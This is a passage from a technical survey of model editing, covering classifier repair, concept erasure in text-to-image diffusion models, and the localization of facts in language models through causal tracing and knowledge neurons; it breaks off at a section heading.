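An edit that makes the later layers treat snow as road might harm classes for which snow is a useful cue, such as skis. Another 246 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images contained snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. The overall loss is small, but the 246 images are spread over many classes, and accuracy on one of them could have fallen further. Santurkar and colleagues advise against such an edit if some class cannot be recognized without snow.

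The second case concerned a *spurious feature*, a cue that a model relies on even though it isn't part of what the model should recognize. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. If a teapot has a piece of paper on it with the word "iPod", CLIP tends to classify the teapot as an iPod. The team photographed six household objects with no paper, with blank paper and with the "iPod" paper. CLIP classified the objects with blank paper correctly, so the word caused the errors.

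For the edit, they pasted the typed word onto an ImageNet picture of a can opener. The same picture with a white patch served as the original. This one pair corrected all the errors on the six objects, as did a pair made from a real photograph of the teapot. The can opener is the stricter test because it was not one of the six.

Santurkar and colleagues compared this with two kinds of fine-tuning. *Local* fine-tuning trains only the chosen layer, and *global* fine-tuning trains that layer and every later one. Local fine-tuning corrected some of the errors. With the right settings, global fine-tuning corrected most of them, but the model then associated the word "iPod" with the class used in training, for example "teapot". It also became less accurate on pictures of actual iPods.

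### A larger test with altered concepts

Both practical test sets were small, so the team built a larger one automatically. A segmentation network found every region showing a given concept, such as wheels or grass, in an existing set of photographs. A style-transfer network then gave those regions a new texture, such as wood, graffiti or snow, while keeping their shapes. The team kept a concept only if altering it lowered accuracy by at least 15% in three or more classes. They also excluded cases where the concept was the object itself, because a classifier can't reasonably be expected to tell a terrier from a poodle when both have a wooden texture.

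Each edit used a few pairs from a single class, for example three cars with wooden wheels. The test then covered other cars and also other classes with wooden wheels, such as scooters. It counted only pictures that the classifier had recognized before the alteration, and measured

$$\text{errors corrected}=\frac{N_{\text{before}}-N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}$$

where $N_{\text{before}}$ and $N_{\text{after}}$ are the numbers of altered pictures misclassified before and after the edit. If wooden wheels cause 50 errors and the edit leaves 35, it has corrected 30%. If it leaves 60, the score is −20%. The researchers considered only settings that lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images by at most 0.25%.

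Editing and fine-tuning both corrected many errors on the class that supplied the examples, even when the test used a different wooden texture. With three examples, editing often reduced errors on the other classes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it corrected. Giving fine-tuning more examples, or allowing it a larger loss of overall accuracy, often made it worse on those classes. The pattern held for VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes.

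Removing the rank-one restriction made the edits much less effective. Santurkar and colleagues infer that the restriction keeps the layer from overfitting to a few examples. Edits worked better when the optimizer matched activations over the whole picture rather than only under the mask, perhaps because the unaltered regions then helped preserve the other associations. Both practical cases used the whole picture, so the user's mask helped create the altered picture but did not limit the optimization.

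### Choosing the layer

The team tried the edit at several layers and step sizes without first locating the faulty rule in the network. For each concept and texture, they kept the combination that corrected the most errors on a validation set. In VGG16, editing worked better at deeper layers, both for the class that supplied the examples and for the others. The researchers had too few real photographs of snow and iPods to spare any for validation, so they made those edits at the last convolutional layer, based on the synthetic test.

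This selection qualifies the claim that the method needs almost no data. The edit uses no labels, but the validation set consisted of 30% of the altered pictures with their labels, including pictures from classes other than the one that supplied the examples. A user with only one example pair would have to rely on the general finding that late layers work best.

### Finding what a classifier depends on

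Researchers can also use the altered pictures to diagnose a classifier before editing it. If its accuracy on a class falls when only the grass changes, its predictions for that class depend on grass. When Santurkar and colleagues changed the grass, VGG16's accuracy fell by 25% on croquet balls and did not change on collies. The collie result makes it less likely that the unnatural texture alone caused the errors.

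Repeating this for many concepts shows which ones the classifier relies on to recognize each class. It relied on dresses to recognize a groom, on people to recognize a tench (a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera) and on roads to recognize a racing car. The results also vary between networks. Changing the trees lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30%, but VGG16's by less than 5%. The method can only reveal concepts that the segmentation network can find, and it tests the effect of changing a concept's texture, not removing it.

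A newer diagnostic method, described by Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, applies to models that cut a picture into square patches and process each patch as a token. It deletes one of a picture's 196 patches at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. It then divides the average fall for patches outside a box drawn around the object by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object. The method needs no list of concepts, and watermarks were among the cues it exposed. But it shows only where a cue is, so a person still has to work out what the cue is. It can also underestimate a cue such as grass that fills many patches, because deleting one patch leaves the rest.

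### Learning which weights to change

Santurkar's method starts with a named concept, but often a user knows only that the model got a picture wrong. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, designed an editor for this situation. It takes one misclassified picture and its correct label, and a hypernetwork selects the weights to fine-tune. If $\phi$ stands for the model's weights and $\Delta\phi$ for the change that fine-tuning would make, the edited weights are

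$$\phi^\star=\phi+m\odot\Delta\phi$$

Here $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones over the weights, unrelated to the mask over pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

A mask over the whole model would be too large to learn, so the team first narrowed the search. They fine-tuned different groups of three consecutive layers on 100 pictures of volleyballs that the model had mistaken for basketballs. Changing the MLP layers in blocks 8 to 10 of the model's 12 gave the best balance between correcting similar errors and preserving other predictions. The hypernetwork chooses among the neurons in those three layers.

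Training it takes many errors with known corrections, which are expensive to collect. Yang and colleagues produced substitutes by pasting a patch of one photograph onto another. Call the original $x$ and the pasted version $x'$. The hypernetwork proposes a mask for $x'$, and five gradient steps on the selected weights try to restore the prediction that the model made for $x$. Training then adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce

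$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\phi}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\phi^\star}(\cdot\mid x')\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The first term measures the difference between the two predicted distributions, and the second penalizes masks that select many weights. The pairs resemble Santurkar's images of snowy and clear roads, except that the pasted patches are random and don't represent a particular fault. Training took about nine hours on one graphics card. To make an edit, the user supplies the correct label, and ordinary fine-tuning changes only the selected weights.

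The team tested single edits on 18 groups of errors. Sixteen groups held photographs, such as the volleyballs, that the original model misclassified but a stronger model classified correctly. The other two held generated pictures, one in the style of oil paintings and one under stage lighting. After each edit, the team measured generality as accuracy on the rest of the group. They measured locality on 2,071 unrelated pictures about which the model had been nearly undecided, since those predictions change most easily.

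Most methods corrected the classifier's error on the edited picture almost every time, and the learned masks gave the best trade-off between generality and locality. A version of ROME, the rank-one method for language models, generalized poorly. Masks for errors in the same group overlapped far more than those for errors in different groups, which suggests that the hypernetwork had learned something about the type of error. Choosing the right weights matters most when an edit can change only a few of them. Random masks fell significantly behind the learned masks when less than 1.65% of the model's weights could change, and did about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that favours few changes.

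Generality here is easier to achieve than in Santurkar's test. All the pictures in a photographic group share one correct class, so an edit that favours "volleyball" over "basketball" would score well. Only the generated groups, with 22 and 32 classes, test whether a correction carries over from one class to another.

### Later tests of vision transformer editing

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, questioned the choice of MLP layers, finding that attention has more influence on a vision transformer's predictions. Their method identifies the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) most responsible for an error, removes the corresponding features, and learns a projection that protects other predictions. It outperformed earlier editors on generality and locality. Yang's team had rejected attention because fine-tuning it damaged unrelated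 predictions. The two findings are compatible, since removing what a few heads contribute is a much narrower change than retraining whole attention layers.

The learned masks did badly on medical images. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *X-Edit*, trained a separate hypernetwork for each of six diagnostic tasks and compared the results with those of their own method. X-Edit solves for the weight change directly and restricts it to directions that the activations of 500 correctly classified training images hardly use. The table gives the errors each method fixed and the change in test accuracy, in percentage points. Fine-tuning fixed every error.

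| Task | Errors | Fine-tuning: accuracy | Learned mask: fixed | Accuracy | X-Edit: fixed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 14 | −0.94 | 12 | −3.27 | 14 | −0.36 |
| Skin (DermaMNIST) | 93 | −4.04 | 77 | −28.38 | 92 | −1.00 |
| Organs | 3 | −0.03 | 3 | +0.06 | 3 | +0.23 |
| Retina | 38 | −3.50 | 27 | −9.25 | 38 | −0.50 |
| Liver fibrosis, task 1 | 11 | −29.79 | 6 | −33.33 | 11 | −5.68 |
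| Liver fibrosis, task 2 | 8 | −56.74 | 1 | 0.00 | 8 | −4.25 |

On the skin images, the learned mask fixed fewer errors than plain fine-tuning and lowered accuracy seven times as much. But Yang and colleagues designed it to fix one error at a time, and these tasks contained up to 93. Unlike the mask, X-Edit also uses correctly classified training images. The comparison counts repairs only on the edited images, so it doesn't measure generality. X-Edit might be fixing individual images without correcting the fault behind them.

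Matching an altered picture to its original has held up better. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, retested the snow and iPod cases on three vision transformers. One of their baselines, adapted from Santurkar's work, trains the model to match the target representation directly. On the snowy pictures, it raised the accuracy of one model, ViT-B/32, from 53.4% to 73.9%. Kim and Do's own method estimates how snow shifts a picture's final representation and trains the last block to subtract that shift. This method reached 76.2%, but accuracy varied by more than 20 points from class to class, so the small difference is not strong evidence that it works better than the baseline. On the iPod pictures, the baseline raised the same model's accuracy from 76.7% to 91.1%, and the new method raised it to 99.0%.

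### What the user has to know

Santurkar's method requires the most knowledge from its user, who must know, as Yang and colleagues point out, which concept causes the error, where it is in the picture and which familiar concept should replace it. This knowledge also lets the correction extend to other classes, because the pair of pictures specifies which difference the classifier should ignore. If the user blames snow for an error caused by poor light, the edit will correct the wrong thing. Kim and Do's method likewise needs pictures of an object with and without the disturbing concept.

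The learned masks require only misclassified pictures and their correct labels. X-Edit also needs pictures the model already classifies correctly, or at least stored statistics of the model's activations on them. Because the labels don't show why the model made an error, each method has to determine how far the correction should extend.

All these methods assume that someone has already noticed a fault. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, studied the earlier stage, when nobody knows whether a vision model is faulty. They planted faults in models, such as colour channels in the wrong order, and gave the models to a language-model agent. The agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where it diagnosed the fault correctly, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong.

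## Changing and removing concepts in text-to-image models

The GANs that Bau and colleagues edited take only random numbers as input, so a user had to mark pictures to show which rule should change. A text-to-image model also takes a written prompt, and a user can describe an edit to the model in words. The edit may change a concept, so that roses come out blue, or remove one, so that the model no longer produces a given object, style or person. This removal is called *concept erasure*. Model owners want to erase copyrighted styles, the faces of real people and explicit content.

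The alternative to editing a model is to retrain it from scratch on filtered images. For Stable Diffusion, an openly released model, this takes more than 150,000 GPU hours and may achieve little. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 4,703 risky prompts to several versions of the model and counted the body parts that a nudity detector flagged. Version 1.4 produced 743, and version 2.1, which its developers had retrained on filtered data, still produced 586. Editing version 1.4 reduced its count to 182 with the UCE method and 111 with MACE.

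### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, often over about 50 steps, until a picture remains. During training, the network receives pictures with noise added and learns to predict the noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed form of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. A separate text encoder converts the prompt into one vector per token, the *embeddings* $c_1, c_2, \dots$

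The prompt influences the picture through the *cross-attention* layers. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes the mechanism as selecting the relevant tokens for each location in the picture. Each location supplies a query vector $q$, and two matrices project every text embedding:

$$k_i=W_Kc_i,\qquad v_i=W_Vc_i,\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_i}{\sqrt m}\right)v_i$$

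Here $m$ is the length of the vectors $k_i$. The vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the attention keys and values. The keys determine which locations respond to a word, and the values determine what the word adds there. If we treat the two matrices as associative memories, both use the embedding $c_i$ as their key, and the stored value is $k_i$ for one matrix and $v_i$ for the other.

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) edits $W_K$ and $W_V$ because these matrices process only text. Stable Diffusion uses the same text embeddings at every step, so an edit computed from a few phrases applies throughout generation and to every picture. The matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's weights.

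### TIME: giving one phrase the meaning of another

The method of Orgad and colleagues, TIME, takes a source prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt such as "a pack of blue roses". It pairs the embedding $c_i$ of each source token with the embedding $c_i^*$ of the same token in the destination prompt. The token "blue" has no partner and drops out, but the text encoder has already mixed its meaning into the embedding of "roses". The original matrix $W_0$, which may be either projection, gives the target $v_i^*=W_0c_i^*$. The new matrix should produce the targets without moving far from the old one:

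$$W_1=\arg\min_W\sum_i\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalize change. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_i(W_1c_i-v_i^*)c_i^\top+\lambda(W_1-W_0)=0$$

Collecting the terms with $W_1$ and multiplying by an inverse gives the closed-form edit, where $I$ is the identity matrix:

$$W_1=\Big(\lambda W_0+\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

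The edit requires no training and takes about 0.4 seconds. Orgad and colleagues tested it on 104 requests, such as making dogs green. The share of pictures that matched the new description rose from 10.5% to 88.1% on the edited prompt, and from 12.3% to 69.0% on related prompts such as "a puppy". On similar prompts that the edit should not affect, such as "a cat", the share that matched the old description fell from 90.1% to 68.3%.

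The formula explains the damage to neighbours. With a single embedding $c$, it reduces to

$$W_1=W_0+\frac{(v^*-W_0c)\,c^\top}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}$$

This is a rank-one update along the raw key, so it shifts the outputs for other embeddings in proportion to their overlap with $c$. Orgad and colleagues saw this effect when they tried to balance the sexes in pictures of professions. Editing the model to show software developers as women more often also made it show CEOs as women more often, and professions with the same stereotype affected each other most.

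*ReFACT* (2023) edits the text encoder instead. Its tests include replacing one object with another, such as an apple with an avocado, a task TIME was not designed for.

### UCE: naming what should stay

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced TIME's general penalty with a list of concepts to preserve. Let $E$ be the set of concepts to edit and $P$ the set to preserve. UCE minimizes

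$$\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2$$

and the same steps as before lead to

$$W_1=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

If the preserved embeddings don't span every direction, the last matrix has no inverse. UCE therefore also preserves the coordinate directions. If it preserves nothing else, it becomes TIME. MEMIT, a method for inserting many facts into a language model, has a similar formula.

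Suppose we want to remove the style of Kelly McKernan, one of the artists who sued the maker of Stable Diffusion in 2023. The text encoder turns the name into an embedding $c$, taken at the name's last token, and the word "art" into $c^*$. The target is $v^*=W_0c^*$, the matrix's current output for "art". The names of other artists go into $P$. The formula then gives new $W_K$ and $W_V$ matrices for every cross-attention layer in less than a minute total. Afterwards, a prompt with McKernan's name should produce a picture in no particular style.

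For one erased concept, the solution simplifies. With $C=\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top$,

$$W_1=W_0+\frac{(v^*-W_0c)\,(C^{-1}c)^\top}{1+c^\top C^{-1}c}$$

The direction $C^{-1}c$ is the same as in the rank-one GAN edit, except that the listed concepts replace the generator's usual keys. The GAN edit met its target exactly, while UCE balances meeting the target against preserving other concepts.

Two made-up embeddings show the gain from UCE over TIME. Let the erased artist be $(1,0)$ and another artist be $(1,1)$. TIME with $\lambda=0.1$ moves the erased artist's output 91% of the distance to "art", and shifts the other artist's output by the same amount. If UCE preserves the other artist, along with the coordinate directions at weight 0.1, it moves the erased artist's output 84% of the distance to "art" and shifts the other artist's output by 8% of that distance.

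Gandikota and colleagues listed 1,000 artists, erased some from the model and preserved the rest. They generated images from ordinary captions and measured how well the images matched the captions (CLIP score, higher is better) and their Fréchet Inception Distance from real photographs (FID, lower is better).

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
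| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

General quality holds until about 100 artists have been erased, then collapses. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. But the preserved list shrinks as the erased list grows, so the table can't show whether the collapse comes from erasing more artists or preserving fewer. In another test, they erased ten artists and had to preserve about 500 others to protect the remaining styles.

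Objects were easier to erase. When the team erased ten kinds of object one at a time, without a list of concepts to preserve, a classifier's recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, and its recognition of the other nine did not fall.

### MACE: a hundred people at once

Lu and colleagues noticed that editing a concept's name leaves traces of the concept in the rest of the prompt. A text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the words around "airplane" also carry some of its meaning. MACE first uses a closed-form edit like UCE's to map each of these words to the output it would have if the prompt said "sky" instead of "airplane".

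The second stage removes the name's own effect. For each concept, MACE trains a separate low-rank change (LoRA) to $W_K$ and $W_V$, which reduces the attention that the name receives in the part of the picture where the concept would appear. Training concentrates on the later denoising steps, because the early steps produce only a vague face that Bill Clinton shares with Bill Murray, and changing them would damage images of other people named Bill.

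Adding up 100 such changes would make them interfere, so a last closed-form step looks for one matrix that gives each name the output its own LoRA would have given. Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and tried to keep 100 others:

| Version | Erased people still recognized | Kept people recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First stage only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| LoRAs combined by weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
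| LoRAs combined in closed form, uniform steps | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Both the merging step and the focus on later denoising steps mattered, but the model still lost about one in ten of the people it was meant to keep. The balance between erasure and retention also worsened as the number of erasures rose from 10 to 100.

In a companion test with 100 artistic styles, MACE kept the FID at 12.7 while UCE's rose to 77.7. Gandikota and colleagues had measured 15.1 for UCE with the same number of artists. Much of the difference between the two UCE results is probably due to how many concepts were preserved. Gandikota and colleagues preserved 900 artists in their test, while Lu and colleagues mention that UCE had only 100 people to preserve in the celebrity test.

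Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEED* that UCE's compromise always leaves some error on the preserved concepts, and that these errors add up over many erasures. SPEED allows only changes that leave every preserved output exactly as it was. Each unrelated concept added to the preservation list removes one direction in which the matrix can change, so SPEED drops the concepts that the erasure would hardly affect anyway. It erases 100 concepts in five seconds.

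### Sparse edits and better directions

These methods were developed on small models. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, found that closed-form erasure works much less well on Stable Diffusion XL, which has 340 million weights in its text projections, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. They attribute this to the penalty on squared changes, which spreads tiny adjustments over the whole matrix. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives 80–90% of them to zero. This problem has no closed-form solution, so SPACE uses repeated updates, and 1,000 of them take under two minutes.

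The table shows the share of XL's pictures that CLIP recognized as being in the named style after each method erased Van Gogh. Concept Ablation fine-tunes the model to treat the target as a more general category.

| Method | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Hokusai | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| UCE | 86% | 94% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Concept Ablation | 76% | 88% | 82% | 100% | 92% |
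| SPACE | 72% | 88% | 58% | 100% | 74% |

SPACE erases more than UCE, but the Picasso column makes it hard to accept Novello and Tonello's claim that SPACE offers the best balance. Concept Ablation removed nearly as much of Van Gogh's style as SPACE did, and far less of Picasso's. SPACE may remove more of Picasso's style because it penalizes the weights themselves as well as the change to them, and so deletes most of the original connections, probably including many that other styles need. The case for SPACE is stronger on nudity. In version 1.5, UCE reduced the share of nude pictures on a standard set of prompts from 67% to 39%, while SPACE reduced it to 21%.

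Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, looked for a better direction. Earlier work had subtracted from each attention value the part that lies along the target's value $t$. But Snoopy's value also contains whatever all cartoon characters share. Their method, CARE, collects the values of $M$ concepts to keep as the rows of a matrix $B$ and subtracts along

$$d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

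The inverse downweights directions that the kept concepts use heavily, as $C^{-1}$ does in the rank-one edits. A large $\gamma$ brings back the plain direction $t$, while a small one gives more weight to preserving the kept concepts. When CARE removed Snoopy from version 1.4, pictures of Mickey Mouse changed less than under the earlier method (an FID of 4.4 against 5.7, measured from the original pictures), and Snoopy was erased slightly better. When it removed both characters, Mickey was harder to erase than before. CARE changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone, so anyone who runs the model can switch it off.

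*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a bounded measure of cosine similarity in cross-attention space and reports a good balance when erasing celebrities, styles and nudity.

### Newer generators

SD3.5 and Flux pass text and image tokens through the same transformer layers. Every layer updates the text embeddings, so they are no longer fixed, which removes part of the reason for editing the projections. Infinity-8B is an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. It builds a picture from coarse to fine, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already made.

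Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, compared UCE with their own method, BLOCK, on these models. In all of the models, text enters the image network through a narrow layer. BLOCK replaces this layer with a *transcoder*, a small network trained to give the same output through a large set of features, of which only 32 are active for any token. To remove "Van Gogh", BLOCK finds the features active on those tokens and rewrites their output weights so that together they give the output for an empty prompt.

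The comparison uses three measures, all given as percentages. *Unlearning accuracy* is how often a classifier does not find the removed concept in pictures made from prompts that name it. *In-domain retain accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on other concepts of the same kind, such as cubism after removing Van Gogh's style. *Cross-domain retain accuracy* is its accuracy on the other kind of concept, such as dogs after removing a style. The rows for unedited models are calculated from the classifier's accuracy on their pictures.

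| Model | Method | Style: removed | In-domain | Cross-domain | Object: removed | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | Unedited | 37.9 | 62.1 | 94.3 | 5.7 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| | UCE | 61.8 | 61.9 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 60.9 |
| | BLOCK | 69.6 | 67.3 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 93.0 | 67.5 |
| Flux | Unedited | 68.2 | 31.8 | 95.3 | 4.7 | 95.3 | 31.8 |
| | UCE | 67.4 | 34.8 | 76.6 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 36.4 |
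| | BLOCK | 88.6 | 36.1 | 96.4 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 38.2 |
| Infinity-8B | Unedited | 36.8 | 63.2 | 96.4 | 3.6 | 96.4 | 63.2 |
| | UCE | 76.8 | 58.8 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 69.4 | 56.6 |
| | BLOCK | 85.4 | 63.7 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 95.7 | 61.4 |

Some of these scores should be compared with those of the unedited models. Unedited Flux rarely draws a recognizable style, so it already scores 68% on style removal, and UCE's 67% there means it removed nothing. The low retention scores for styles likewise reflect the models' limited ability to draw them before editing. BLOCK's advantage is clearest on Infinity-8B, where it removed more than UCE and did almost no damage, while UCE lowered accuracy on objects by more than 25 points. On SD3.5, UCE removed more objects than BLOCK but harmed the remaining ones more.

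BLOCK also works better when requests arrive one at a time. UCE's score dropped sharply as Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten styles in sequence, because each edit started from weights that earlier edits had changed. BLOCK redirects the same features whatever order the requests arrive in. However, it needs about 100 minutes of preparation on SD3.5, where UCE needs seconds. It also removed 53% of styles missing from the transcoder's training prompts, compared with 71% of the others.

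### Gone from the output or gone from the model

All of these scores measure the images a model produces when prompted. They don't show that the model has lost the ability to draw the concept, and the way the edits work suggests that it often hasn't. UCE gives McKernan's name the keys and values of "art" but doesn't change the layers that turn such vectors into brushwork. BLOCK doesn't alter the image network beyond the layer where the text enters. Kumar and colleagues call their edit persistent because nobody can simply detach it, which doesn't show that the concept is gone from the model. Most of the methods described in *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure, work similarly, by redirecting the concept to a replacement or a blank prompt, or by making the model ignore the word.

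TIME's edits succeeded mainly when the unedited model could already draw the destination prompt well (a correlation of 0.73). This is expected, since the method reconnects words to abilities the model already has.

Attacks have often recovered erased concepts, and Kim and Qi (2025) collect such attacks in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Recovery matters more once a model's weights are public. A company that runs the model on its own servers can combine an edit with filters on prompts and images, but it cannot enforce those filters after publishing the weights, so the edit has to work without them.

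## Locating facts in a language model, and whether location tells where to edit

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the picture through the cross-attention layers, so an editor knows where to begin. But the design of a language model doesn't show which of its billions of weights make it place the Space Needle in Seattle. Meng and colleagues therefore used a method called *causal tracing* to locate a fact before editing it. Tracing pointed to the MLP layers in the middle of the model. Editing those layers works well, but it works about as well even for facts that tracing locates elsewhere, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about what tracing contributes.

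### Three runs of the same prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct completion $o$ is "Seattle".

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter records the hidden state at every position and layer, along with the probability $P[o]$ of the right answer.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to $P_*[o]$.
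3. In the *corrupted run with restoration*, the input is equally noisy, but at one position $i$ and one layer $l$ the experimenter puts back the hidden state from the clean run. The later layers then continue as usual, and the probability becomes $P_{*,\,\text{clean }h_i^{(l)}}[o]$.

The *total effect* is the probability lost to the noise, and the *indirect effect* of a hidden state is the part that this state alone brings back:

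$$\text{TE}=P[o]-P_*[o],\qquad \text{IE}=P_{*,\,\text{clean }h_i^{(l)}}[o]-P_*[o]$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, gives an example with a similar prompt. The probability of "Seattle" was 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% with noise, so the total effect was 92.2 percentage points. If restoring one state raised the probability to 40%, the indirect effect of that state would be 39.9 points. Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of each state's indirect effect.

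Researchers can also restore only what the MLP layer or the attention layer adds to a hidden state. One layer adds little, so they usually restore the contributions of several neighbouring layers together. A peak at one layer in the resulting map therefore describes a band of layers around it.

### The middle layers of GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states in the last layers, at the last position of the prompt, could recover much of the loss, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from them. They also discovered a second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single vector recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

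At this early site, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention contributions recovered only 1.6. To test whether the earlier states worked through the MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state but froze the later MLP contributions at that position at their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention made no comparable difference.

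This led them to propose the *localized factual association hypothesis*, in which each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that encodes the subject and adds remembered properties of that subject to the hidden state. Attention in the higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They thus located a fact by component (the MLP layers), depth (the middle of the model) and position (the subject's last token). Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. They tested the hypothesis with ROME, a rank-one change to the matrix $W_{proj}$ of one middle layer, and took its success as confirmation that these layers can store facts.

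Attention in GPT-2 XL reaches only earlier positions, so whatever the middle layers add at the end of "Space Needle" cannot depend on what the prompt goes on to ask about the building. But the site does not depend on this restriction. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in models that fill in masked words and can see the whole text from every position. They found the same early site in both of their main models and in two ordinary language models of matching size, although the peaks in the masked models were weaker and more spread out.

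### Knowledge neurons

A year before Meng's work, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had looked for facts at a finer scale. Where Meng treats the whole matrix $W_{proj}$ as one memory, Dai treats each neuron of an MLP layer, with its own column of that matrix, as a separate entry. The team worked with BERT, which fills in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score neuron $i$ in layer $l$, they raised its activation gradually from zero to its actual value $\bar w$ and added up how the probability $P$ of the right answer responded:

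$$\text{Attr}\big(w_i^{(l)}\big)=\bar w_i^{(l)}\int_0^1\frac{\partial P\big(\alpha\,\bar w_i^{(l)}\big)}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\,d\alpha$$

For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the top score. They then discarded those that did not recur across different wordings of the same fact, since these might respond to grammar or to a particular word. About four *knowledge neurons* per fact remained, partly because they adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average for each relation lay between two and five.

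Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation shifted the probability by less than 2% in either direction. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

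Most of these neurons were in BERT's top layers, while Meng's early site is in the middle layers. The two methods may well have found different stages of the same recall, since Dai and colleagues searched only at the blank, where the model forms its answer, and Meng's early site is at the subject.

Later work has questioned whether each fact has a fixed set of neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) divided facts by whether their neurons stay consistent and found that inconsistent ones are widespread. It proposes that the neurons depend on the query, so different wordings of one fact can use different neurons. A method based on this idea erased facts from LLaMA3-8B 8% and 9% better than two baselines.

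Neurons tied to a person or place have been more stable. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond strongly and evenly to many prompts about the same subject. For 99% of 200 well-known subjects, the best candidate lay in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of the Obama neuron by −3 reduced the model's normalized recall score for facts about Obama to about 12% and hardly affected its recall of facts about Trump. The suppression test worked for 131 of the 200 neurons.

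The team also replaced the names in questions with a placeholder and activated the matching neuron at that position. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another subject's neuron. They tuned the activation strength for each subject, which inflates the result, and the effects were weaker in the six other models.

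These neurons seem to give access to everything the model has learned about a subject. Suppressing one removes many facts at once, so editing it would be a poor way to change only Obama's birthplace. Yona and colleagues changed activations while the model ran and did not edit the weights.

### A test on 652 facts

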